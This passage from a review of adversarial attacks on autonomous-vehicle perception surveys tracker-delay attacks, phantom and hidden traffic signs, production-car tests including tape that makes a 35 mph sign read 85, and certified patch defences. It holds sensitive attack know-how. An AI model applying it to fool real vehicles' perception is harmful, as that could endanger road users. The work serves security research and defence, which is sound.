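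The test favoured the attacker in one respect, since the noise could be as visible as necessary. It also used only the loss that raises scores, without the two that shrink boxes and match them to old tracks. The attack's effect depended on the scene. The number of tracks grew at least 82-fold in six of the seven videos, but only 1.2-fold in the seventh.

Tracking accuracy collapsed as well. The usual measure, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

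$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FP + FN + IDSW}{GT}$$

where $FP$ counts false detections, $FN$ missed objects, $IDSW$ the times a track switches to another object, and $GT$ the real objects in all frames. MOTA has no lower limit, because a tracker can report any number of false objects. Here it fell from 57.57% to −1,544.08%. The tracker produced 189,508 false detections in a test with 12,075 real ones, and the number of missed pedestrians rose from 3,860 to 8,263. SlowTrack's noise may be hard to see, but an attack this strong would be obvious from the tracker's output.

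The delay was far longer in a single run with BoT-SORT-ReID, which, like BoostTrack+, compares the appearance of objects. Average tracking time rose from 0.11 to 26.65 seconds per frame.

### TrackFlood attacks trackers behind NMS-free detectors

The Jetson test used a detector with NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked trackers that receive their boxes from YOLOv10, YOLO26 or RT-DETR. They take the scores of all candidate boxes before the detector makes its final selection, because the final list provides no useful gradient. For each box they compute

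$$w_i = \sigma\big(50\,(c_i - 0.25)\big)\, m_i$$

where $c_i$ is the score, 0.25 is the confidence threshold, and $m_i$ excludes boxes in the grey padding around the image. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A score of 0.05 gives a weight of almost 0, 0.24 gives 0.38, 0.26 gives 0.62 and 0.90 gives 1. The attack then raises $L_{\text{flood}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{spread}}$, where

$$L_{\text{flood}} = \sum_i w_i, \qquad L_{\text{spread}} = \text{Var}_w(b_x) + \text{Var}_w(b_y)$$

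The flood term is a smooth count of the boxes above the threshold. The spread term is the weighted variance of their horizontal and vertical positions, $b_x$ and $b_y$. It is meant to keep phantoms far enough apart to become separate tracks.

The spread term probably had little effect. The positions run from 0 to 1, so each variance is at most 0.25 and the whole term adds at most 0.05 to the objective, while one more detection adds 1. The paper doesn't test the attack without the spread term.

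The smooth count worked poorly on RT-DETR, perhaps because it barely raises the scores of boxes far below the threshold. For this detector, Gu and colleagues replaced the flood term with a loss that pushes every box's score towards 0.55, however low it starts.

They made one universal perturbation for each detector and each limit on pixel changes, using KITTI driving video, and timed the detectors and trackers on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors took 0.99 to 1.01 times as long on perturbed images as on clean ones. The table shows the combined time of detector and tracker relative to clean images, followed by the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. OC-SORT is another tracker that matches boxes by their movement.

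| Detector | ByteTrack, limit 8/255 | ByteTrack, limit 32/255 | OC-SORT, limit 8/255 | OC-SORT, limit 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1.47×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% | 2.11×, 0% | 13.54×, 100% |
| YOLO26 | 1.18×, 0% | 3.10×, 0% | 1.37×, 0% | 5.09×, 72% |
| RT-DETR | 1.09×, 0% | 1.90×, 26% | 1.11×, 0% | 2.19×, 78% |

At the smaller limit, where no pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, the slowdown has no practical effect with these two trackers. Even the slowest 1% of frames with YOLOv10 and ByteTrack took about 10 milliseconds. The larger limit, which the paper treats as a stress test, allows changes of up to an eighth of the brightness range. At that limit, YOLOv10 returned 238 objects per frame instead of about 6. YOLO26 returned only 98, which explains its smaller slowdown.

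These results come from 593 frames held out from a shared pool of KITTI frames, so some may closely resemble frames used to make the patterns. A separate test applied the smaller limit to four complete videos that the attack had not used. Total time with ByteTrack rose on average to 1.29 times normal for YOLOv10, 1.14 for YOLO26 and 1.05 for RT-DETR.

A large fixed processing time can hide the tracker's slowdown. BoT-SORT spends 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame estimating how the camera has moved. The attack made tracking take 3.08 times as long on average with this step switched off, but only 1.23 times as long with it on, although the tracker received the same boxes.

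All the TrackFlood patterns are digital changes to the whole image, not printed patches, and the attacker needs full access to the detector. Many of the phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a driving system could ignore. Discarding these classes before tracking would remove those phantoms, though an attacker could try to create only phantom vehicles and pedestrians.

### What a cap on the tracker costs

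Gu and colleagues' defence passes only the $K$ highest-scoring detections in each frame to the tracker. The next table shows how much this cap hurts performance on clean images and how much it helps under attack at the smaller limit, with ByteTrack as the tracker.

| Detector | Cap | Clean detections kept | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
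| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

Capping RT-DETR at 10 detections removes 58% of its normal detections to avoid an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. The cap would be more useful against the stronger attack, but the paper reports no test of that. The detection percentages count every detection on clean images, whether correct or not, so the loss of real objects could be smaller or larger. A second version of the defence, which allows three detections in each part of the image, kept 33% of RT-DETR's detections and 88% of YOLO26's.

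A cap on detections per frame can let high-scoring phantoms crowd out real objects, just as a low limit on the boxes entering NMS can. False tracks can also still accumulate. With a cap of 10 and tracks that last 30 frames, the tracker could hold about 300 false tracks.

TrackShield limits the number of both tracks and detections in each round of matching, limits new tracks, and deletes suspicious ones. In the Jetson test, this reduced tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds and lowered MOTA on normal video by only about one point. Under attack, however, the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real pedestrians, more than it missed without the defence.

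Gu and colleagues argue that a poor result that arrives on time still gives a backup system a chance to react. But an almost empty list of pedestrians looks like the list for an empty street, so the backup system would also need a warning. The caps could provide one, because at least one cap took effect in every attacked frame but in only 11% of normal frames.

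## Which attack goals change what a vehicle or traffic system does?

A detector's box goes through several more steps before the car acts on it. A tracker has to confirm the object, the software may compare it with other sensors and a map, and a planner then decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes. Any of these steps can prevent a detection error from changing how the car drives.

| Error | What the vehicle might do | What might prevent it |
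|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | Brake for nothing, or obey a sign that isn't there | A tracker that waits for several detections, a depth sensor that finds nothing, a map without the sign |
| Wrong label | Follow the wrong rule, such as a higher speed limit | A map with the right limit, a driver who notices |
| Shifted box | Stop for a parked car, or fail to brake for one ahead | A depth sensor that measures the true position |
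| Delay | React late | A second sensor with its own processing |

The error also has to come at the right time. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ after a delay $\tau$ needs the distance

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with hard braking of 6 m/s² and no delay, this is 15 metres. If the detector first reports a phantom stop sign at 10 metres, the car can't stop in time for it. If a patch hides a real stop sign until the car is 25 metres away and then fails, the car still has room to stop.

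### Hidden stop signs at which the car still stopped

Baidu Apollo's tracker starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). These rules filter out some phantoms, but they are better at keeping real objects from disappearing. At 20 frames per second, if a patch has an independent 50% chance of working in each frame, a phantom has a 48% chance of gaining a track within one second. A real object that already has a track has a 12% chance of losing it in the same time.

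Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed signs from three earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then deleted stop-sign detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The attacks had hidden the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and detector, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line at speeds where it would have stopped for an ordinary sign.

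Most of the successful frames were taken too far from the sign to matter. With Zhao and colleagues' pattern, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. The 71% average for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLOv2 is also misleading because YOLOv2 did not detect even the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. More than half of the distance ranges in that average would therefore count as successes even without the attack.

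The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion. A sign's width in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance. For a car at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The camera therefore records four times as many frames with the sign near 30 pixels wide as near 60. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally often during optimisation. The new method, SysAdv, samples them in proportion to $1/s^2$ and leaves out distances at which the car could no longer stop.

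With SysAdv, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of simulated runs on average, but the results depended on speed. One attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in every run at 35 mph and in none at 25 mph, though a further change raised the 25 mph rate to 10%. A slower car can brake later, so the patch has to keep working at closer range, where this one was weak.

The older attacks did not score zero in every test. When the team simulated gentler braking at 35 mph, one older attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. An older pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs on average before the redesign.

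### Thirty tests on four production cars

Production cars don't expose their detectors' outputs, so an outsider can judge an attack only by what the driver sees or what the car does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested.

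One car displays only stop signs, two display only speed limits, and one displays both, which makes five combinations of car and sign. The team tested three published attacks: Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, Zhao and colleagues' hiding pattern, and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They optimised each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign and 30 tests in all.

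Each car passed each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need to see a stop sign before the car passes it, but a speed limit as the car passes, because these cars show a new limit only then.

The attacks succeeded on all three drives in two of the 30 tests (6.67%) and failed on all three in the other 28. Both successes were against stop signs on the car that displays both types. One used Eykholt and colleagues' attack made on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' attack made on YOLOv5. In their original papers, the three attacks had success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% on detectors they were not made on, an average of 51.6%. FTE had the highest of these rates and had also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its tests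 here.

The original papers' average is based mostly on frames in which the detector missed the sign, while the car test's average is based on whole drives past it. The team also had to rebuild all three attacks without the original code. Under the original conditions, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt version of Zhao and colleagues' attack did better, at 84.5% compared with 60.5% for the original.

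They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because they count all sales of the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assume that every model of a brand behaves like the one on the roof.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs they had already detected. To check, they parked each car, held up an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present on every drive, even after a minute, and cleared it only when they passed its location. Trackers, by contrast, usually keep a lost object for less than three seconds.

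The fourth car, which displays only stop signs, never did this, but it still resisted all six hiding attacks, so memory can't explain why they failed on it. The only car the attacks fooled does store stop signs. Memory probably makes hiding harder, but the attacks must also have transferred poorly to the cars' detectors. The team calls memory a potential major factor, but their tests don't separate its effect from that of poor transfer.

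### One moment or every moment

If a car stores any sign it detects, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the detector could find the real sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. A success rate averaged over frames doesn't show this difference. For example, an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average of 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack.

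Wang, Xie and colleagues turn this into two formulas. They divide the distance $d$ over which the detector can see the sign into $n$ segments and measure the success rate $f_i$ in each. If the car moves at speed $v$ and needs to detect a sign for a time $t$ to store it, the approach contains $d/(vt)$ separate chances. The estimated success rates for hiding and appearing are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_i^{\text{hide}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - f_i^{\text{appear}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

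A hiding attack must succeed at every chance, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. With ten independent chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding succeeds with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, and appearing with probability $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or about 99.9%.

Both formulas assume that the chances are independent, but on a real approach they are not, because light, viewing angle and the car's detector stay much the same from one second to the next. If an attack worked either throughout an approach or not at all, both kinds would succeed 50% of the time. The real difference between their success rates lies somewhere between zero and the difference the formulas give.

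The formulas also show that the slow test speed made the attack less likely to succeed. If a sign is visible from 30 metres, the storing time is one second, and the patch has a 90% probability of hiding the sign each time the car has a chance to detect it, the attack succeeds on 75% of approaches at 25 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The slower car has five times as many chances to detect the sign.

To apply the formulas, the team printed attacks from earlier papers, filmed them outdoors and ran research detectors on the video. Against the detectors used to make them, the three hiding attacks succeeded in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames, but their SysHA scores were only 5.2% to 45.1%. Zhao and colleagues had published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. Their hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames, but its estimated system-level success was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for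 the appearing attack. On six detectors not used to make the patterns, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

These estimates average over storing times from 0.05 to 1 second. At the short end, they count every camera frame as an independent chance, although neighbouring frames look almost the same. The team also never showed a car a sign for less than a second. The true gap may therefore be smaller.

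Memory also reduces the benefit of improving an appearing attack. Adding Zhao and colleagues' nested design to Eykholt and colleagues' appearing attack raised the average success per frame by 22%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

All tests on the four cars used hiding attacks. The advantage of appearing attacks in production cars is a prediction from the formulas, and nobody has compared both kinds on the same cars. Ma and colleagues' DiffSign posters put false signs on the displays of two production cars in 97% of drives, which fits the prediction, but the team didn't test a hiding attack for comparison.

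### A phantom that comes too late

A brief false detection can put a symbol on a display, but braking takes time. Ma and colleagues also tested their false stop sign, the DiffSign poster, in PASS, a simulation platform for attacks on complete driving systems. The car stopped for it in all ten runs. The car never stopped for Zhao and colleagues' poster or for either version of NDD, the earlier text-to-image method, including the one with the word "STOP" on it.

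Ma and colleagues attribute this to distance. In their outdoor videos, YOLOv3 detected DiffSign's poster from as far as 30 metres, but detected Zhao and colleagues' poster from only about 15, even though that poster was made on YOLOv3. By the braking formula, a car travelling at 30 mph can just stop within 15 metres if it brakes hard. A car with sign memory could still show the late detection on its display, so the attack would count as a success under SysAA even if the car didn't stop.

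Real cars have braked for phantom objects, but not for ones created by optimisation. A Tesla that had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as a camera stopped for a stop sign in a billboard advertisement. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, conclude that when the camera and the other sensors disagreed, the car treated the phantom as real. When the group projected a pedestrian onto the road, the test car slowed from 18 to 14 mph.

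Depth sensors would be even less help in rejecting a printed poster of a sign, because the poster is a solid, flat object beside the road, like a real sign. They are more useful against a phantom pedestrian or car, because a real one would have a body that reflects radar or laser light.

Some devices only warn the driver, so a phantom changes the vehicle's motion only if the driver reacts to it. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes printed advertisements that one such device, the Mobileye 630 PRO, read as road signs. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* recounts a similar test, in which a drone projected a false sign onto a building. The device notified the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h, but the car did not accelerate.

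A driver can also prevent harm when the car does act on an error. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tested attacks on a production cruise-control program with simulated interventions by the driver and automatic emergency braking. The study found that drivers and basic safety systems play an important part in preventing harm, though the attack it tested is not a printed patch.

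### A 35 mph sign read as 85

The clearest case of a wrong label changing a car's speed comes from the security company McAfee. Its researchers designed stickers that made a sign classifier misread speed limits, then put them on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The cars displayed 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and found that lengthening the middle bar of the 3 with a strip of black tape about 5 cm long was enough to cause the same error.

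On these cars, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the detected limit. When the researchers tried this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. A map with the correct limit could have overridden the camera's reading, or the driver could have noticed the wrong number on the display before tapping the lever.

The tape was not an adversarial patch, since no one optimised its pixels. It made the digit look more like an 8, and a person could see how. The demonstration shows that a wrong label can make a car speed up, but not how often an optimised patch would do so. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee describes that test as very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016 and that its latest cars apparently did not rely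 on sign recognition.

A car's memory of signs complicates relabelling, because the detector may read the same sign differently as the car approaches. Wang, Xie and colleagues distinguish two designs. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If newer readings replace older ones, the car uses the last speed limit it read before passing the sign. For a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong symbols alternate or appear together. They did not test which design the cars use.

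Maps probably didn't affect the 30 hiding tests, because no map would contain signs placed temporarily on a roof. The team found 13 US car brands that offer sign recognition, and the websites and manuals for 12 of them, including all those tested, mentioned only cameras. These cars may still use maps, but the documentation gives little reason to expect them to detect a false speed limit by checking one.

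### When a shifted box blocks the lane

A small error in position can have a large effect if it pushes a measurement past a limit in the planner. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched for such limits in planners from Apollo and Autoware. To decide whether a lane is blocked, Apollo adds a 0.4-metre safety margin to the side of each stationary obstacle and checks whether the remaining gap is at least 2.11 metres, the width of the car.

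If a parked car juts 0.4 metres into a lane 3.5 metres wide, the gap is 3.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.7 metres, and Apollo can drive on. If a patch shifts the parked car's box by a third of its width, or 0.6 metres, towards the middle of the lane, the gap shrinks to 2.1 metres. This is just below the limit, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. The shifted box would still count as a correct detection on the usual accuracy measure.

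Wan and colleagues placed ordinary objects, rather than patches, near the road and found nine flaws in three planners, seven of which could make the car stop permanently. In their simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles that were completely off the road stopped the car on an empty street. The objects were real and the software located them correctly, so better detection would not have helped. Phantom detections in the same places could have the same effect if they passed the tracker, but real cardboard boxes are simpler for an attacker who only wants to stop a car.

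There is still little evidence that patches themselves cause such position errors in a complete system. ControlLoc's driving tests did not show the patch to the simulated camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) put patches on trucks in a driving simulator, where the patches shifted boxes and created phantom objects. But it only ran the detector on sampled images, so the test measured the detector's errors and not how a car would respond to them.

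### Late reactions

A delay attack can work without a false object reaching the planner, because the delay directly increases $\tau$ in the braking formula. At 30 mph, a half-second delay adds 6.7 metres to the 15 metres the car needs to stop. This extra distance is why the imposed delays led to crashes in most of the SlowTrack simulations.

A test that checks only whether the car eventually detected the sign would miss such failures. *RACF* (2026), which describes a defence for autonomous cars, counts a trial as a success only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance, so late braking counts as a failure. Defences can also cause delays. *AdROD* (2026) compares two versions of a defence in a simulated car approaching an altered stop sign. At high speed, the version that waits several frames to confirm an attack uses up more of the braking distance than the version that runs continuously.

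A second sensor can compensate for a camera delay only if it works in the current conditions and can trigger the brakes independently of the camera. In the DetStorm simulation, the laser sensor did not work in rain. Even a working laser sensor would not help if the planner waited for the camera's output before combining the sensor data.

### Traffic lights and security cameras

Shapira and colleagues' patch, which makes a detector label a car as a bus, could turn a traffic light green sooner if the controller gives buses priority based on the camera alone. A controller that also requires a radio signal from the bus would not give the car priority. The experiments measured only the detector's output, so they don't show whether any light would change.

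In security systems, too, if an alarm goes off whenever the detector reports a person, a phantom has to appear only once to trigger it, while an intruder has to stay hidden all the way across the camera's view. Requiring several detections in a row would stop brief phantoms, but not a poster that consistently produces a phantom in front of a fixed camera. A guard who looks at the picture would see only a poster, though repeated false alarms might make the guard slower to respond to a real one.

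### Staged attacks and accidental errors

According to the abstract IACR posted in January 2020 for the work on projected phantoms, such attacks had not yet occurred in the wild, possibly because attackers were deterred by the risk of exposing their identity. The vehicle results above come from staged tests and simulations, so they don't show how often anyone has tried such an attack on public roads.

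Similar errors happen without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* includes pictures of a Tesla's display after the car misidentified a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light.

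## Which defences work against phantom, relabelled and shifted boxes?

Researchers designed most patch defences against attacks that hide objects. A defence that helps a detector find a real pedestrian doesn't necessarily stop it from reporting a phantom one, and comparisons of defences often omit this distinction. For example, the table of object-detector defences in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists "patch attack" as a single category, regardless of the attacker's goal.

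### Finding the patch and blanking it out

*Segment and Complete*, by Liu and colleagues, removes the patch before the detector processes the image:

1. A small neural network, the segmenter, estimates for every pixel the probability that it belongs to a patch, and marks the pixels above 0.5.
2. A shape-completion step fills the gaps in the marked area, on the assumption that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes.
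3. The software turns the completed area black and passes the image to the unchanged detector.

Liu and colleagues first trained the segmenter on tens of thousands of images with patches made to attack the detector. They then made new patches to attack the segmenter itself and trained it on those. This second stage needs no labelled objects, because the position of each pasted patch is already known.

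Shape completion compares the marked pixels with every possible square of side $s$. It blacks out the whole square if

$$\frac{d}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels on which the marks and the square disagree. Suppose the segmenter finds 7,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 patch and wrongly marks 500 others. Then $d$ is 3,500 and the ratio is 0.35. The software starts with a tolerance $\gamma$ of 0.10, finds no match, and raises it to 0.37, which is enough to cover the patch completely.

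For a fixed tolerance, this step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch whenever the segmenter's error is within that tolerance. The search weakens the guarantee because it stops at the first match. If the segmenter marked only a 25 by 25 square inside the patch, the software would cover little more than that square and leave most of the patch visible.

The table shows the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO images with 100 by 100 patches. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and includes it when optimising the patch. Local gradient smoothing is a filter that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

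| Defence | No patch | Attack on the detector only | Attack on detector and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The three filters seem to work well until the attacker takes them into account. Segment and Complete loses only one point under such an attack, mostly because of its second training stage. With the first stage alone and no shape completion, the mAP under this attack was 18.7, and the second stage raised it to 40.5.

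A later study by Zheng and colleagues found Segment and Complete easy to bypass. They optimised universal patches to hide people from detectors and made versions that also targeted each defence. Liu and colleagues had used a different attack, and their 200 steps per image may have been too few to find the segmenter's weak points.

PAD, a removal method that uses a large segmentation model, held up much better in Zheng and colleagues' test. They attribute this to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through the model, so an attacker who gets around this might still succeed. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. On photographs of printed patches, it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them, which has the same effect as a hiding attack.

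### Does removal get rid of a phantom?

Blanking out the patch should work against appearing attacks, because the evidence for the phantom is the patch itself. It should also work well against off-object patches, because blacking out an empty piece of wall removes little that the detector needs. Restricting a detector's use of spatial context, as Saha and colleagues did, also helps against off-object patches, but it can't stop a phantom on the patch, where all the evidence is local.

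The *Segment and Complete* paper tests its defence against phantoms on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each patch made to be detected as an object of a chosen class. An attack counts as successful if the detector reports that class at the patch, using the same thresholds as in the DisPatch tests. The defence lowered the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%.

The test set contained 138 photographs of six patches, so these rates correspond to a drop from 11 photographs to 3. The patches were weak even without the defence, because their makers had optimised them on other detectors. The makers had also not tried to evade the defence, and Liu and colleagues had trained the segmenter on photographs of the other 54 patches. The measure excludes phantoms of other classes, which were more common in the DisPatch tests.

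Phantoms that look like ordinary pictures are probably harder to remove. Zheng and colleagues tested Segment and Complete against two kinds of natural-looking patch made to hide people, and it raised the detectors' average precision by less than 0.2 points, compared with 18.5 points for a common noisy patch. The natural-looking patches were weaker attacks, so there was less lost precision to recover, but the segmenter also missed most of their area. It might miss the DiffSign posters too. Zheng and colleagues improved the results by retraining the segmenter on a much more varied set of patches. These scores are all for hiding attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about phantoms.

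### What happens to the object under the patch

Removing an adversarial pattern can turn a wrong label into a missing object if the pattern covers most of the object. The patch that makes a detector report a car as a bus covers only part of the hood. If the software blacks it out, most of the car remains visible and the detector can probably still recognise it. ShapeShifter's pattern fills the whole red area of a stop sign, so removing it would leave little more than the white letters. The detector would no longer report a person or a sports ball, but it might not report a stop sign either.

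Liu and colleagues argue that blanking loses no information when the attacker has already overwritten the patch area. That is true for an opaque sticker, but a detector may still struggle with a black square in the middle of an object. They suggest training detectors on images with random black blocks, and filling in the missing area instead of blacking it out.

Most of the digital tests can't show how well removing the patch restores labels or boxes, because their patches could cause any type of error and mAP combines all errors into one number.

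*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) puts randomised defensive patches into the image. It assumes that the attacker knows the full method and has every defensive patch prepared in advance. It considers only attacks that make the detector miss or misclassify a real object, so it does not cover phantoms on an empty wall. *AntiStyler* (2026) defends against patches by removing visual style from the image.

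### A proof that an object cannot vanish unnoticed

All of these defences could fail against a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain objects, no patch of a given size can succeed, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for patches that hide objects.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that estimates only where there are objects. The second model has a receptive field of 33 pixels, so a small patch can influence few of its outputs. Along one side of the image, a patch of width $p$ affects at most

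$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

outputs, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ the stride. For a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, that is 8 outputs per side, or 64 of the 2,304 in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The model combines its outputs in a way that limits how far those 64 can change the result. If it finds an object where the ordinary detector reports no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert.

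Xiang and Mittal tested their system with YOLOv4 on KITTI's road scenes and proved that, for 30.6% of objects, a patch far from the object could not hide it without triggering an alert. This share fell to 10.9% for a nearby patch and 2.1% for one on the object. The system also raised a false alert on 1.7% of clean images. At 30 frames per second, that would average one false alert every two seconds, though the alerts would probably cluster because neighbouring frames look alike.

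DetectorGuard checks only for missing boxes. If the ordinary detector reports a box where the second model finds nothing, DetectorGuard treats this as a miss by the second model and keeps the box. This rule lets it use an inaccurate second model while losing less than one point of average precision on clean images, but it also lets every phantom through. A wrong label passes too, because a "sports ball" box over a stop sign satisfies the check as well as a "stop sign" box would. A shifted box also passes if it still covers enough of the object.

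Xiang and Mittal focus on hiding attacks because they consider them the most basic threat, and they argue that a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. That argument is weaker for signs, for which they suggest passing each box to a separate image classifier that is certified against patches. But the best such classifier at the time lost more than 20 points of accuracy on clean images in a standard benchmark. DetectorGuard avoids most of that loss by ignoring many of its second model's mistakes. A system that relies on the classifier for its labels can't do this.

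### ObjectSeeker certifies the right label but keeps the wrong one

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies more objects by hiding parts of the image from an ordinary detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, blacking out one side and then the other, which makes 120 runs.

In the street photograph, which is 1,000 pixels wide, the vertical lines are about 32 pixels apart. The pedestrian extends from pixel 400 to pixel 464. If a patch begins at pixel 500, at least one line passes between the pedestrian and the patch, and blacking out everything to the right of that line removes the patch and leaves the pedestrian whole. The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is, because some of the 120 images will exclude it wherever it is.

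ObjectSeeker combines the boxes from these runs with those from the original image. It discards any masked-image box with more than 60% of its area inside an original box of the same class, then merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily.

For a square patch covering 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 58.9% of VOC objects against distant patches, 46.7% against nearby ones and 18.0% against patches on the object. The detector's average precision on clean images dropped from 94.3% to 92.9%. The 120 extra runs require a lot of computation, but with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, they cut the time to 40 milliseconds per image.

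For a certified object, the certificate guarantees that the output contains a box with the right label that touches the object. It doesn't rule out other boxes, however, and ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image. If a patch makes a car look like a bus, the detector finds a "bus" box in the original image and a "car" box in some masked images. ObjectSeeker keeps both because their classes differ, so it reports the car twice, once as a bus and once as a car.

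That may be enough at a stop sign, where a car that receives both labels can still stop, but not against an attacker who only needs the false label to appear, as with the bus patch.

Phantoms are not covered. A phantom in the original image stays in the output, and masked images that leave the patch visible can add more phantoms.

The standard certificate also barely constrains a box's position, since a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Xiang and colleagues therefore built a second version that guarantees a box with an IoU above 0.5. It certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object. ControlLoc puts its patch on the target car, where this version offers no guarantee. Even a certified box could be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width, and the attacker's box may remain in the output next to it.

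### Why a proof against phantoms is hard to state

A certificate against hiding guarantees that the detector will find a given real object whatever the patch looks like. An equivalent certificate against phantoms would guarantee that the detector reports nothing at the patch, whatever it shows. But an attacker could make the patch produce exactly the pixels the camera would record if a pedestrian were standing there, so a detector with this guarantee would also miss a real pedestrian who produced the same pixels.

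Let $R$ be the region of the patch, $x$ an image of an empty road, and $x'$ an image that differs from $x$ only inside $R$ because a real pedestrian is there. For a detector $f$, the two requirements are

$$f(x') = \text{nothing} \quad \text{(no phantoms)}, \qquad f(x') = \text{pedestrian} \quad \text{(accuracy)}$$

A detector certified against all phantoms in $R$ would have to miss every real object small enough to fit there, because a phantom and a real object can give it the same pixel values. This would matter a great deal in practice, since 44.6% of the objects in KITTI cover less of the image than the small patch in the DetectorGuard tests.

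Wrong labels raise the same problem when the patch covers the whole object. If someone pastes a picture of an 80 km/h sign over a 50 km/h sign, no image-based rule can require the detector to report 50.

A guarantee could still cover phantoms away from the patch, or boxes much larger than the patch. Xiang and Mittal outline an uncertified defence along these lines that uses a robust classifier to check every box and deletes those classified as background. This will probably remove a false box if the patch takes up only a small part of it, but the classifier may confirm the false label if the patch fills the box. Xiang and Mittal consider this acceptable because a patch has no defined class. However, this case matters most when a car stops for a printed poster detected as a stop sign.

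### Comparing a box with other evidence

If a system can't tell from the pixels alone whether an object is real, it needs other evidence. PercepGuard tries to expose wrong labels by comparing an object's label with its motion over time. Nassi and colleagues' countermeasure for projected phantoms examines context, surface and reflected light.

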